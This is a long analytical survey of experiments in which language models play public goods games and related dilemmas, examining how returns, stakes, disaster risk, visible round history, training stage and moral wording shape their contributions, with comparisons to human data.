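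Each of these figures seems to come from a single run of 200 choices, since the score at R = 2 equals that of the first of five default runs. Contributions in those five runs ranged from 6.4% to 15.3% and averaged 9.4%. A sixth run at R = 2 would have a 95% chance of falling between 0% and about 20%, so the 17.1% at R = 4 isn't unusual by itself.

The nine runs are more convincing taken together. Contributions in the three runs at R = 1 or below were lower than in any of the five at R = 2, and contributions in the run at R = 4 were higher than in any other run. If R made no difference, this order would occur by chance about once in 504 tries. LLaMA therefore probably did respond to the return, but the size of the response is very uncertain because there was only one run at R = 4.

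LLaMA contributes 5% at R = 0, where contributions help nobody, so this may be the amount it gives away for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. If it gives away the same amount for those reasons at R = 4, where it contributes 17%, the other 12 points or so need another explanation, such as some concern for the other players or a greater tolerance for mistakes that reduce its payoff less.

The 5% comes from three runs, or 600 choices, and very different behaviour could produce it. LLaMA might give away all its tokens in one choice out of twenty, at random. Or all ten agents might give everything in the first round, see the result, and give nothing in the other nineteen, which also gives 5%. The first pattern would mean that the model keeps making errors, and the second that it corrects its mistake after one round.

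The floor was also measured with one particular setup, at a temperature of 1. At R = 2, LLaMA contributed 66% at temperature 0 and between 16% and 29% at temperatures from 0.2 to 0.8. One of GPT-4's rewordings of the prompt raised its contributions to 32%. Huang and colleagues didn't repeat the R = 0 tests under these conditions, so we can't tell how much of the 66% was error. A floor can be subtracted from a result only if both were measured with the same prompt and temperature.

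Gemini 1.5 Pro contributed nothing at any of the five returns, or at any of the six temperatures at R = 2. Across the rewordings it never gave more than 2.8%. Contributing nothing is correct play for an agent told to maximise its own tokens. It would also fit a fixed habit of answering zero, or an agent that values the other players' tokens at less than 0.17 of its own, the weight at which contributing breaks even at R = 4.

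### Three players, with a loss between 3% and 63%

The three-player experiment has the widest range of private returns of any game in the table where contributing always helps the group. In each round, an agent either contributes 10 tokens or keeps them. An agent that contributes gets back 3.67 of its own tokens at the lowest return and 9.67 at the highest, where it loses only 0.33 tokens by contributing. The researchers ran ten-round games with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large and GPT-4o, in English and in Vietnamese, and told the agents how many rounds there would be.

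Cooperation rose with the return R for all three models and in both languages, in most rounds. The researchers plot the cooperation rates without giving the values, so the size of the increase can't be determined precisely. The number of runs is also unclear, because it is given as ten per condition in the design description but as eight for Claude, ten for Mistral and six for GPT-4o in the results section.

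The prompt included worked examples, which affect how to read the rise. They ought to rule out the simplest misunderstandings. With R = 2, they showed that everyone gains 10 tokens if all three agents contribute, that a lone contributor loses 3.33, and that everyone gets zero if nobody contributes. But they left out the case that makes the game a dilemma, in which an agent keeps its tokens while the other two contribute. That agent gains 13.33, more than the 10 it would gain by contributing too.

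An agent that relied on the examples alone could therefore mistake the game for a coordination problem, where contributing is best if the others contribute too. As R rises from 1.1 to 2.9, the reward for joint contribution in the examples grows from 1 token to 19, and a lone contributor's loss shrinks from 6.33 tokens to 0.33. Such an agent would contribute more at higher returns even if it valued only its own payoff.

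The prompt told agents to maximise their personal payoff, and also told them that they were either cooperative or selfish. Selfish agents contributed about 2% of the time with Claude, about 1% with Mistral and never with GPT-4o. Because these overall rates are so close to zero, the selfish agents can't have responded much to R, and nearly all of the rise must come from the cooperative agents. A selfish agent is right to refuse even at R = 2.9, because contributing still costs it a third of a token.

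If the word "cooperative" gave an agent a fixed weight of, say, 0.5 on each of the others, it would keep its tokens at R = 1.1 and contribute at both 2.0 and 2.9, so the curves for the two higher returns would be the same. The researchers report that cooperation increased with the multiplier across the range, which fits a varying weight, growing tolerance for small losses, or the coordination mistake. As discussed earlier, results for returns between 1 and N can't separate these causes.

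Translating the prompt also changed contributions, although the payoffs stayed the same. Agents with a cooperative role contributed up to 29 percentage points more in English than in Vietnamese. The gap was largest for GPT-4o and almost absent for Mistral. With a gap this large, one can't infer how much an agent values the other players from its contributions in a single language.

The researchers suggest that English text carries clearer cues about fairness and reciprocity, or that the models learned different cultural norms from each language. This is hard to accept because the paper gives conflicting accounts of its own results. The researchers sorted play in the Prisoner's Dilemma into known strategies. The main text lists Vietnamese among the languages most associated with constant defection, but according to the appendix, Vietnamese had the most unconditional cooperation and English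 had the most constant defection. A more modest explanation would be that the models have a weaker command of Vietnamese, or that the translated prompts differ slightly.

### Twenty-five models and three returns

The four-player games in the table come from a much larger 2026 experiment, which tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Players could contribute up to 10 tokens, at an MPCR of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8. These conditions are close to those for groups of four in the 1984 experiment on people, so they would allow the table's most direct comparison between models and people.

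However, the study's headline cooperation rates pool the three public goods games with four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games, so they can't show whether a model gave more at an MPCR of 0.8 than at 0.3. There is also some doubt about the payoffs the models were given. The study describes the pot as multiplied "by MPCR" and then shared equally. Taken literally, an MPCR of 0.8 would turn 10 contributed tokens into 8 for the whole group, so contributing would leave the group worse off. But the study also calls full contribution the best outcome for the group, which is true only under the usual definition of MPCR, so the table follows that definition.

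When models face the same set of returns, their pooled rates range from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's four largest models are between 69% and 71.5%, and its two smaller Haiku models are near 40%. OpenAI's models range from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%. Over time, the rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while the rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% with Gemini 3.

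People contributed an average of 37.7% in Zelmer's collection of public goods experiments, which the study cites for comparison. Some models contribute far less than that and others far more. The differences between models are therefore at least as large as the effect of more than doubling the MPCR in the 1984 experiment, which raised contributions by 38 percentage points in groups of four and 26 in groups of ten.

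The study concludes that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability. But the models didn't all face the same opponents. Sixteen of them, mostly cheaper ones, played against each other and against scripts that follow a fixed strategy. The nine largest played only against scripts, with one trial per condition. Many models reciprocate, so their average cooperation depends heavily on their opponents. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% after its opponent had defected. The difference in opponents could therefore explain part of the 30-point gap between Anthropic's large and small models.

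### Contributions and treatment effects

Researchers also sometimes vary the return to check whether another result still holds. *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) studied how groups of small models develop social norms. Twelve agents played 20 rounds in groups of four, with 10 tokens each and R = 1.6, so the MPCR was 0.4, the private return −60% and the break-even weight 0.5.

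In some conditions, the researchers asked every agent after each round what others typically contribute and what one ought to contribute, and included the answers in its later prompts. These questions raised contributions in all four models, by 0.58 tokens for GPT-4o mini, 0.93 for Qwen 2.5 7B, 1.02 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.39 for Mistral 7B. The increases equal 6 to 14 percent of the endowment. LLaMA 3.1 70B changed its contributions by a similar amount in GAMA-Bench when R rose from 1 to 4.

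Repeating this experiment at an MPCR of 0.5 or 0.8 would test whether the questions still have the same effect, which is separate from whether contributions follow the return. Suppose a model gives 3 tokens without the questions and 4 with them at an MPCR of 0.4, and 7 and 8 tokens at 0.8. The questions add one token at both values, and contributions also rise sharply with the return. If the model instead gave 3 and 4 tokens at both values, the questions would still add one token, but contributions would not change with the return. A finding that "the results hold at other returns" could describe either case, so it would not show whether contributions follow the return.

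Muralidharan and colleagues also used prompts to give each agent a random tendency to cooperate. This is reasonable for studying how a varied population reaches agreement, but it means the experimenters partly determined the general level of contributions. A test of the return's effect on contributions would be better without these assigned tendencies.

### Slopes in models and people

In the 1984 experiment, people's contributions rose by 8.4 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in the MPCR in groups of four, and by 5.8 points in groups of ten. A straight line through LLaMA's five results rises by 3.2 points for the same increase.

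A line through GPT-3.5's results rises by 3.3 points, about the same as LLaMA's. But GPT-3.5's results vary so much that the margin of error is several times the slope, so the data are consistent both with no response to the return and with a response as strong as people's. The two models differ much more clearly at R = 0, where GPT-3.5 contributed 58% and LLaMA less than 5%. Studies should therefore report the slope together with the contribution at a return where giving helps nobody.

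The MPCRs in the human and model experiments barely overlap. People played at values from 0.30 to 0.75 in 1984, and LLaMA played at values from 0 to 0.40. LLaMA's contributions hardly changed below 0.1. Between 0.2 and 0.4, the part of its range closest to the human data, they rose by about 5 percentage points per 0.1 increase in MPCR, or about 4 using the average of all five runs at R = 2. This slope is not far from that of people in groups of ten, but LLaMA contributed less, giving 17% at an MPCR of 0.40, compared with 33% for people at 0.30.

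The slopes are also hard to compare because LLaMA was told to collect tokens and the people were not. An agent that followed this instruction perfectly would have a slope of zero below R = N, so a steeper slope would mean that LLaMA followed its instructions less well, regardless of how well it understood the game. A fair comparison would require leaving the goal open for the model too.

The seven-player results add little, because each model was run only once at each return other than 1.6, and because the threat of punishment gave agents a reason to contribute that was unrelated to R.

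None of the experiments in the table has an MPCR above 1, where selfish players should start contributing. The three-player game comes closest, at 0.97. Raising R from 2.9 to 3.1 in that game would turn the loss of a third of a token into an equal gain. Agents with a selfish role, who contributed at most 2% of the time, should then contribute every time. If they still refused, they would be acting out the word "selfish" without considering the payoffs.

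The closest evidence comes from the harmony game described earlier, where cooperating always earns a player more and three recent reasoning models cooperated every time. Players in that game only choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a public goods game with several players, a model also has to work out its own share of the pot, and GPT-3.5's trouble with payoffs suggests that this extra step could affect how weaker models play.

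### Larger stakes at the same return

Experimenters can also change the stakes without changing the return. If every player has 200 tokens instead of 20 and R stays the same, contributing the same share costs a player ten times as much and brings the others ten times as much. The break-even weight doesn't change, so neither a selfish player nor one with a fixed weight on others has a reason to act differently. But a player who makes fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher might act differently.

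The tests so far used the Prisoner's Dilemma. Polachek and colleagues took their design from a study of 162 Japanese students, who cooperated less as the stakes rose from 100 to 200 and 400 yen. None of the three models they tested, all now outdated, showed this decline. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro cooperated slightly more at 400 yen than at 100, and GPT-4 cooperated at about the same rate at every stake.

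The small rise may have come from the order of the questions, which had a clear effect in all three models. Polachek and colleagues used four orders, and each stake's average position was second, so a steady decline in cooperation from one game to the next would cancel out. But the 100-yen game was always first or last, while the 400-yen game was second in two of the four orders. If cooperation fell more between the second and third games than between the first and second, average cooperation would be higher in the 400-yen game than in the 100-yen game even if the amounts had no effect.

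*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* multiplied all payoffs of a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10, with 40 games per setting. The results showed no general effect of stakes across the three models. GPT-4o became more selfish as the stakes shrank, Mistral Large became less selfish, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no consistent pattern.

Some of these differences may be errors. The payoffs were penalties that the agents should have kept low, and the researchers suspect that Claude tried to maximise them in the Vietnamese games with the smallest stakes. But the paper's description of the method ranks the same numbers as if they were rewards, and under that reading the option it labels as cooperation would be defection.

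### Returns that start late

In the games so far, each token starts to pay back in the round it is given. Many real projects, such as a bridge, pay nothing until they are finished. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* introduces a game in which the group has to bear costs before any returns become available. It compares two small models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama3-8B. Groups of Qwen agents free-rode and got stuck in the unprofitable phase, while groups of Llama agents reached the profitable one.

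The study attributes Qwen's failure to its stronger reasoning and Llama's success to vague altruistic intuitions. But contributing nothing isn't always the rational choice in such a game. Suppose every player receives 50 tokens once the pot reaches 100, and nothing before then. If the pot holds 95 tokens, a selfish player gains 45 by adding the last five. Even in the early rounds, a player who expects the others to keep contributing can gain by contributing too. An agent that considers only the current round's return will still free-ride, so the stagnation could just as easily result from a lack of foresight as from stronger reasoning.

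Llama's success doesn't show that it contributed because of the later profits, either. The closely related LLaMA 3.1 8B gave away 80% of its tokens in GAMA-Bench, against its instructions. A model that contributes in almost any game will also contribute in the one game where contributing is profitable. To test whether the later profits made a difference, one would have to remove the profitable stage and see whether Llama stops contributing.

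The researchers found that mixed groups were more likely to escape the deadlock and that external incentives could fail while resources were scarce. Agents also cooperated more, and more steadily, when they exchanged commitments with exact numbers instead of slogans. These results come from two 2024 models with about 7 and 8 billion parameters. Training differences other than reasoning ability could explain the contrast between them.

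### Contributions that prevent a loss

The most thorough recent test, *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), replaces the return with a risk. Several of the researchers behind the three-player game also worked on it. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds a player can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool that never pays anything back. If the pool reaches 120 units, all players keep what they have left. Otherwise, a disaster wipes out everyone's savings with probability p.

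An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round. If all six players give that much, each is certain to keep 20. If nobody gives anything, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk, for an average of 40 × (1 − p). At a risk of 10%, this average is 36 units, so the group does much better by giving nothing. At 90% it is 4 units, so the group does better by reaching the target. The two options have the same average payoff at 50%.

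The same comparison applies to a selfish player who expects the other five to give their shares. That player can pay 20 units, which completes the pool and leaves it with 20, or pay nothing, which leaves the pool at 100 and lets it keep 40 only if the disaster doesn't happen. Contributions should therefore depend strongly on p. According to Huynh and colleagues, groups of people reach the target mostly when the risk is high.

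GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite each played in groups of six copies, with ten games at each of eleven risk levels from 0 to 1. Four of the five models contributed roughly the equal share at every level above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, where a contribution is lost.

Neither concern for others nor a dislike of risk can explain contributions at zero risk. Nobody benefits from them, and groups that give the equal share end with 20 units per player when they could have kept 40. Contributions at a risk of 10% are almost as hard to justify. Consider a player who values everyone's units equally and knows that the other five will each give 20. If it gives its share, the six keep 120 units between them. If it gives nothing, they have a 90% chance of keeping 140 units, or 126 on average. If such a player cares only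 about averages, it has reason to complete the pool only when the risk is above one in seven.

The prompt may have encouraged steady contributions. It called the pool a "climate account," said that the group must reach the target, and twice suggested an equal split, but it gave individual players no goal of their own. Removing the moral and dramatic wording made little difference. When told that only their own final payoff mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk. This suggests that models without a stated goal treat the group's target as their task, whether or not it is worth reaching.

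Even with a selfish goal, most models didn't adapt to the risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna raised its contributions from small amounts at low risk to the equal share at high risk. The selfish instruction made the other models less wasteful at zero risk, but it didn't make them play well at other risk levels.

Misunderstanding is a less convincing explanation here than it was for GPT-3.5. In separate questions that didn't affect the game, Huynh and colleagues asked which plan earns more on average, giving 2 units in every round and reaching the target or giving nothing and missing it. Several models answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but kept contributing the same amount. Apparently a model can work out which plan earns more when asked directly and still not use that knowledge when it plays.

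The questions were easier than the game, though. They offered two complete plans to compare, while an agent in the game has to think of the alternatives itself, add up the pool from the list of past contributions, and guess what the others will do. Two of the models also ran without a reasoning mode. The test doesn't show that the largest reasoning models would behave the same way.

To remove guesswork about the other players, Huynh and colleagues placed one model among five scripted partners whose past moves it could see. In some games, the partners never contributed and the target was out of reach. In others, they gave the maximum and reached the target without help. The best response in both cases is to give nothing, but none of the five models did so. Two of them kept contributing after the outcome was settled, when giving more could only reduce their own payoff.

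Fixed contributions work well when the risk is high, but they leave no margin if a player stops contributing. Six players who each give exactly 2 units per round reach the target of 120 only in the last round. When Huynh and colleagues mixed two models in one group, a single agent that stopped contributing in the final round often made such a group miss the target, whereas groups that had given more than necessary in earlier rounds could still reach it.

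## How contributions change from round to round

Most of the percentages so far are averages over all the rounds of a game. An average of 50% can come from agents that give half their tokens every round, from agents that switch between giving everything and giving nothing, or from a group whose cooperation is collapsing. The table shows six made-up groups of ten agents with 20 tokens per round. Over ten rounds, each group contributes exactly half of its tokens.

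| Pattern | What the agents give | Group average in rounds 1, 2, 3, …, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | everyone gives 10 in every round | 10, 10, 10, …, 10 |
| Fixed types | five always give 20, five always give 0 | 10, 10, 10, …, 10 |
| Alternation out of step | five start with 20 and five with 0, and all switch every round | 10, 10, 10, …, 10 |
| Swinging group | everyone gives 20 in odd rounds and 0 in even rounds | 20, 0, 20, …, 0 |
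| Decline | everyone gives 19, then two fewer each round | 19, 17, 15, …, 1 |
| Rise | everyone gives 1, then two more each round | 1, 3, 5, …, 19 |

The groups' earnings are the same too. A contributed token brings the group the same gain in any round, so at R = 2 all six groups finish with 3,000 tokens.

A graph of the group average shows the swing, the decline and the rise, but the top three groups look identical on it, and distinguishing them requires a record of each agent's choices. Individual contributions can also change differently from the group total, as in the GPT-3.5 run where agents alternated between contributing nothing and contributing everything while the total rose.

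### Why an agent might alternate

An agent may react to its own last result. If it gave everything and saw that the free-riders earned more, it keeps its tokens in the next round. If it kept them and the pot was small, it gives again. Huang and colleagues favour this explanation of GPT-3.5's behaviour. They also found larger fluctuations in games where past results are hard to learn from, such as the bar game described earlier. In that game, if the bar was crowded last time, every agent that reacts to this stays at home, and the bar is empty.

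An agent may also respond to what the others gave. Imitation usually brings the players' choices closer together, but two agents that copy each other's last move will keep swapping moves indefinitely if they start with different ones. If agents instead give more when others gave less, the whole group can alternate between everyone giving after a small pot and nobody giving after a large one.

Alternatively, the agent may ignore earlier rounds and pick either 0 or 20 at random, because they stand out as the ends of the range.

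Copies of one model may also respond alike, which makes them switch together, though it gives no single agent a reason to switch. If ten agents each choose 0 or 20 tokens independently with equal probability, the group average has a standard deviation of about 3 tokens. If all ten always make the same choice, the standard deviation is 10 tokens.

Some of these causes would be detectable in the agents' records. An agent that picks at random and gives everything 59% of the time, roughly GPT-3.5's rate, would switch between consecutive rounds 48% of the time (2 × 0.59 × 0.41), whatever happened before. If the switching rate depended on the last round, the agent would be reacting to something.

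GPT-3.5 contributed 85% at a temperature of 0. At that setting, an agent that only picks between 0 and 20 would nearly always give the same answer, so its group would contribute close to 0% or 100%. A random choice of either 0 or 20 therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless the model's preferred answer at that temperature was a number such as 17.

Records alone can't show whether an agent is reacting to its own payoff or to the other players' contributions, because once it has chosen its own contribution, its payoff depends only on theirs. An experimenter could separate the two by changing R from round to round, so that the same contributions from others produce a different payoff. Placing one copy of the model among scripted partners whose contributions never change would show whether it alternates even when nobody else does.

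Two reasoning models also switched back and forth in the game by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. Some of this switching may have been sensible, because the best contribution there depended on group size and the threat of punishment.

### Qwen models that hold steady or rise

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested whether language models' contributions decline over the rounds, as people's usually do. The paper is a June 2026 working draft by an independent researcher.

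Teo tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, using the rules of a 2008 experiment by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, and compared them with data from 96 people in St. Gallen. Four players stay together for ten rounds with 20 tokens each, at an MPCR of 0.4. These parameters give a private return of −60% and a break-even weight of 0.5.

Teo combined the six model sizes with five temperatures, two levels of numerical precision and three wordings. Each combination was tested with a base model, which only continues text, and an instruction-tuned model, which is trained to follow requests. This made 360 conditions, with 24 groups of four agents in each. The agents saw all earlier contributions and had to reply with only a number. The neutral wording gave them no goal.

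| Player | Change per round, all conditions (tokens) | Last-round contribution, instruction-tuned with neutral wording (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | +0.24 | 9.8 |
| 1.5B | +0.13 | 13.0 |
| 3B | +0.19 | 11.5 |
| 7B | +0.13 | 15.6 |
| 14B | +0.16 | 12.5 |
| 32B | +0.15 | 8.0 |
| People | −0.91 | about 3 |

From the first round to the last, people's contributions fell by about 8 tokens, while the models' rose by 1 or 2. Contributions fell in only a few model conditions, all of which used the 3B model with a competitive wording. The steepest of these declines, 0.63 tokens per round, was smaller than the human decline. Instruction-tuned models started with higher contributions than base models, and larger models settled at somewhat lower levels in the second half of the game.

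Teo also asked the instruction-tuned models what they would give if each of the other players gave a stated amount. For each extra token from the others, the 32B model raised its own contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens, depending on the temperature. This range is close to the 0.5 to 0.7 that Teo cites for people who cooperate conditionally. The 1.5B model raised its contribution by only 0.12 to 0.23 tokens.

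Teo concludes from these results that the larger model responds sensibly to others but doesn't revise its expectations as the game goes on. In this view, a model retrieves a standard way of playing for each type of game and sticks to it.

However, contributions can also stay flat when players revise their expectations after every round. Suppose each of four agents gives 4 tokens plus 0.6 times the average that the other three gave in the previous round. If they start at 10 tokens, they stay at 10. If a constant free-rider replaces one of them, the remaining three drop to 8, then to 7.2, and eventually to about 6.7. Groups of people often include free-riders, but a group of copies of one model may have none. This lack of variety could explain why the copies' contributions don't decline.

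Teo's materials include a prompt for agents to predict the others' next contributions, but the draft doesn't report the predictions. If they rose and fell with the contributions, the claim that the agents don't revise their expectations would be wrong.

### Known and unknown endings

Teo told some agents that the game had ten rounds and others that it had an 80% chance of continuing after each round. The instruction-tuned 32B model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more in the open-ended game. Smaller models and base models contributed about the same in both games.

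By the earlier formula for continuing games, selfish players in this game can sustain full contributions if the chance of another round is at least 50% and they all stop contributing once anyone gives less than the full amount. The game with an 80% chance of another round meets the 50% threshold. It lasts only five rounds on average, so the model can't have contributed more just because it expected a longer game.

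In another version, Teo added a sentence saying the current round was the final one. The 32B model still gave its usual amount at every temperature but one, and Teo treats the exception as noise. People, by contrast, usually contribute less in the last round. Teo concludes that the model associates an open-ended game with cooperation but doesn't reason backwards from a known end.

The same two results would also fit a player that reasons backwards from the last round and cares about the other players. Backward induction removes the strategic reason for giving from all ten rounds, so such a player would give the same amount throughout, out of concern for the others. It would give more in a game with an open end, where there can still be a strategic reason to give. Teo's explanation is more plausible, because a 32B model that answers with only a number seems unlikely to reason this far, but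 the absence of a last-round drop doesn't prove it.

Some larger models stop cooperating in the last round. In the ten-round games of *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, one group of models cooperated more than 54% of the time in round 9 and never in round 10. Full backward induction would have led them to defect in every round, so they seem to have cooperated for as long as they expected something in return. Other models in the study kept cooperating in round 10 and still wrote about fairness and mutual benefit.

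Teo suggests that backward induction appears only in models above 32 billion parameters. Size can't be the whole explanation, because some of the large models cooperated to the end. The larger models also wrote out their reasoning, while Teo's agents replied with only a number, and the larger models' results combine public goods games with Prisoner's Dilemmas and other games. One could separate the effects of size and reasoning by having the same models play Teo's game with and without written reasoning.

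A last-round drop doesn't always come from calculation. In the game by Huynh and colleagues, where players fill a shared pool to avert a disaster, Qwen3-235B skipped its final contribution in 93% of cases. It skipped equally often whether the group needed the contribution or the others' equal shares were already enough, and it almost never stopped contributing earlier when the pool was full.

A player that has given 2 units in each of the first nine rounds has 22 left. Skipping the last contribution is usually a mistake if the group still needs it to reach the target. If the others give their shares, contributing the last 2 units leaves the player with 20 for certain, while skipping leaves it with 22 only if the disaster doesn't happen. Skipping has the better average payoff only when the risk of disaster is below 1 in 11. Qwen3-235B therefore seems to have followed a rule about final rounds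 regardless of how much was in the pool. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly skipped the last contribution only when the group had already reached the target.

### Longer records of past rounds

In a ten-round game, an agent never sees more than nine past rounds. *The Memory Curse* covers games of up to 500 rounds, with prompts that showed anywhere from none to 80 of the past rounds. The title refers to agents cooperating less when they can see more of the past.

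Seven open models each played four games against copies of themselves, including a three-player public goods game, with three runs at each setting. The prompt told agents to aim for long-term rewards and to reason in writing, and it stated a 99% chance of another round. The table shows how often the agents contributed.

| Model | No past rounds | 1 | 2 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
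| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 11% | 100% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8% | 0% | 74% | 75% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 66% | 100% | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4% | 90% | 83% | 63% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4% | 47% | 44% | 20% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 73% | 75% | 23% | 4% |

Most models contributed almost nothing when they saw no past rounds. This is reasonable for a selfish player, because nobody can reward a contribution that leaves no record. Contributions were much higher in most models when one or two past rounds were visible. As the number of visible rounds grew from 2 to 80, contributions fell in five of the seven models. Across all four games, cooperation declined in 18 of the 28 model-game combinations and stayed at 95% or more in the other ten.

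The researchers suggest that a lapse is harder for agents to forget when they have a long record of past rounds. If one agent keeps its token once, the lapse drops out of a two-round record after two rounds, and the group can start afresh. In an 80-round record it stays visible for 80 rounds, and agents that retaliate add further refusals to contribute.

These percentages are averages over whole games, so they don't show when cooperation broke down. The standard deviation across Llama 4 Scout's three runs was 0.2 percentage points with two visible rounds and 24 points with 80 visible rounds. So some of its groups probably settled into cooperation and others into free-riding, depending on what happened early in the game.

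In the trust game, the researchers tested whether the agents were reacting to the content of the record or to its length. They replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, although the agents still saw 80 rounds. The agents were therefore reacting to the record's content, as a conditional cooperator would.

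The researchers also found that models that kept cooperating wrote more about the future in their reasoning. To test whether this reasoning mattered, they trained Mistral 7B on forward-looking reasoning from public goods games. With 80 visible rounds, its contributions rose from 50% to nearly 100%, and it also cooperated far more in the other three games. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so Mistral may have learned to cooperate whatever the situation. The researchers acknowledge that the way they selected examples makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. One could test for this by checking whether the retrained model still contributes in an announced last round.

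The curse was generally weaker when models answered without writing out their reasoning. This may help explain why Teo's agents, which gave only a number and saw nine rounds at most, showed no decline.

### Returns, training and the memory curse

Several of the same researchers then asked whether the memory curse comes from the way developers train models. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven open model families, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, at three stages of training: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and an "aligned" version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played seven games for 200 rounds and saw either the last 2 rounds or the last 40.

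Across the six games with a choice between two actions, the longer record lowered cooperation on average by 1.2 percentage points in base models, 8.1 in fine-tuned models and 10.9 in aligned models. Most of the difference between base and aligned models therefore appeared in the first stage of fine-tuning. Every fine-tuned and aligned model cooperated less with the longer record, while five of the seven base models cooperated slightly more.

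Agents played the public goods game in groups of three and five, with a marginal per capita return (MPCR) between 0.4 and 0.8. Each agent either contributed its single token or kept it. Average contributions were calculated for games with 40 visible rounds.

| MPCR | Private return | Base | Fine-tuned | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −20% | 59.8% | 43.2% | 42.2% |
| 0.6 | −40% | 58.6% | 38.6% | 38.7% |
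| 0.5 | −50% | 57.1% | 35.4% | 35.6% |
| 0.4 | −60% | 57.2% | 33.7% | 31.4% |

For each 0.1 increase in the MPCR, contributions rose by 0.7 points in base models and by about 2.5 points in the two later stages. In the 1984 experiment on people, they rose by 5.8 to 8.4 points. With a 99% chance of another round, selfish agents could sustain full contributions at every MPCR in the table, so an agent that fully trusted the others to do this would have no reason to change its contribution when the MPCR changed.

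Contributions differed greatly between model families, which the averages don't show. Three of the base models contributed in at least 98% of choices at every return, so their choices barely varied with the payoffs or the record. They may have just continued the pattern in the prompt. Among aligned models, DeepSeekMath contributed 3% to 4% and Zephyr 84% to 91%. Contributions by the aligned version of Tülu 3, which is based on Meta's Llama 3.1, fell from 45% at an MPCR of 0.8 to 18% at 0.4, a response about as strong as people's.

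Liu and colleagues report the combined effect of history and payoffs in one model family, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade, averaged over five games including the public goods game. After fine-tuning, cooperation was 2.8 points lower at the worst payoffs than at the best when agents saw two rounds, and 12.1 points lower when they saw 40. In the aligned version, the difference grew similarly, from 4.2 to 12.6 points. So a longer record reduced cooperation more when cooperators gave up more or gained less. This could happen if poor payoffs cause a few more refusals early on and agents with a long record continue to see them. But after later training to follow explicit instructions, the difference did not grow with a longer record. It was 2.6 points with two visible rounds and 0.8 with 40.

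In a separate test, Liu and colleagues gave models scripted records and told them either that the current round was the last or that there was a 99% chance of another. Average contributions in the public goods game were almost the same in both cases, at 73.7% in the final round and 73.2% otherwise. This agrees with Teo's finding that small models don't cut their contributions at the end. The same instructions had a larger effect in a game about sharing a limited resource, where 59% of choices showed restraint when another round was likely and 44% when models were told the round was the last.

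Liu and colleagues also showed models the records of real games or hid the records from them. When another round was likely, showing the record lowered contributions by 16 points in fine-tuned models and 22 in aligned ones. In an announced final round, the reductions were 16 and 12 points, but they varied so much between model families that the true averages could be close to zero. Hiding the record also shortened the prompt, which may itself have affected contributions. If the final-round reduction is real, planning can't explain it, because keeping a token in the last round can't influence anyone's later choices. The models would be responding to how the others had treated them, or copying the behaviour in the record.

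## How wording and other players change contributions

Renaming a public goods game or changing what the other players give does not affect what a player gets back from a contributed token. At least in a single round, neither a selfish player who understands the payoffs nor a player who puts a fixed weight on others' payoffs has a reason to react to these changes. Language models react to both. For comparison, contributions by the aligned models in *COOPSHIFT* rose by about 11 percentage points when the MPCR doubled from 0.4 to 0.8. In a 1984 study, people's contributions rose by 26 to 38 points when the MPCR went from 0.30 to 0.75.

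### A contract, a privacy fund and a chemical plant

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) placed a two-player game in three moral settings and one neutral one, in a simulation called MoralSim. The prompts gave the models no goal. In the contract setting, two business partners have signed an agreement to report their monthly earnings truthfully and pool what they report, so a player who contributes less is lying. In the privacy setting, two rival AI companies pay into a fund that protects users. In the green setting, two makers of household cleaner pay a shared plant to make an ingredient safe.

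In the moral settings, each player gets back the average of the two contributions, so R is 1. A player loses half of each unit it gives and its partner gains that half, so the break-even weight is 1. Backmann and colleagues call R = 1 a degenerate case. Their paper doesn't print the neutral prompt, so the comparison assumes that R was also 1 in the neutral setting.

The table averages four versions of each setting, which differ in whether a scripted partner gave everything or nothing in every round and whether a bad month could bankrupt the player.

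| Model | Neutral | Privacy | Green | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47% | 64% | 73% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34% | 34% | 43% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 79% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 32% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% | 68% | 71% | 81% |
| o3-mini | 7% | 51% | 81% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 26% | 15% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 2% | 32% | 55% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 1% | 2% | 41% |
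| Average | 20% | 47% | 54% | 78% |

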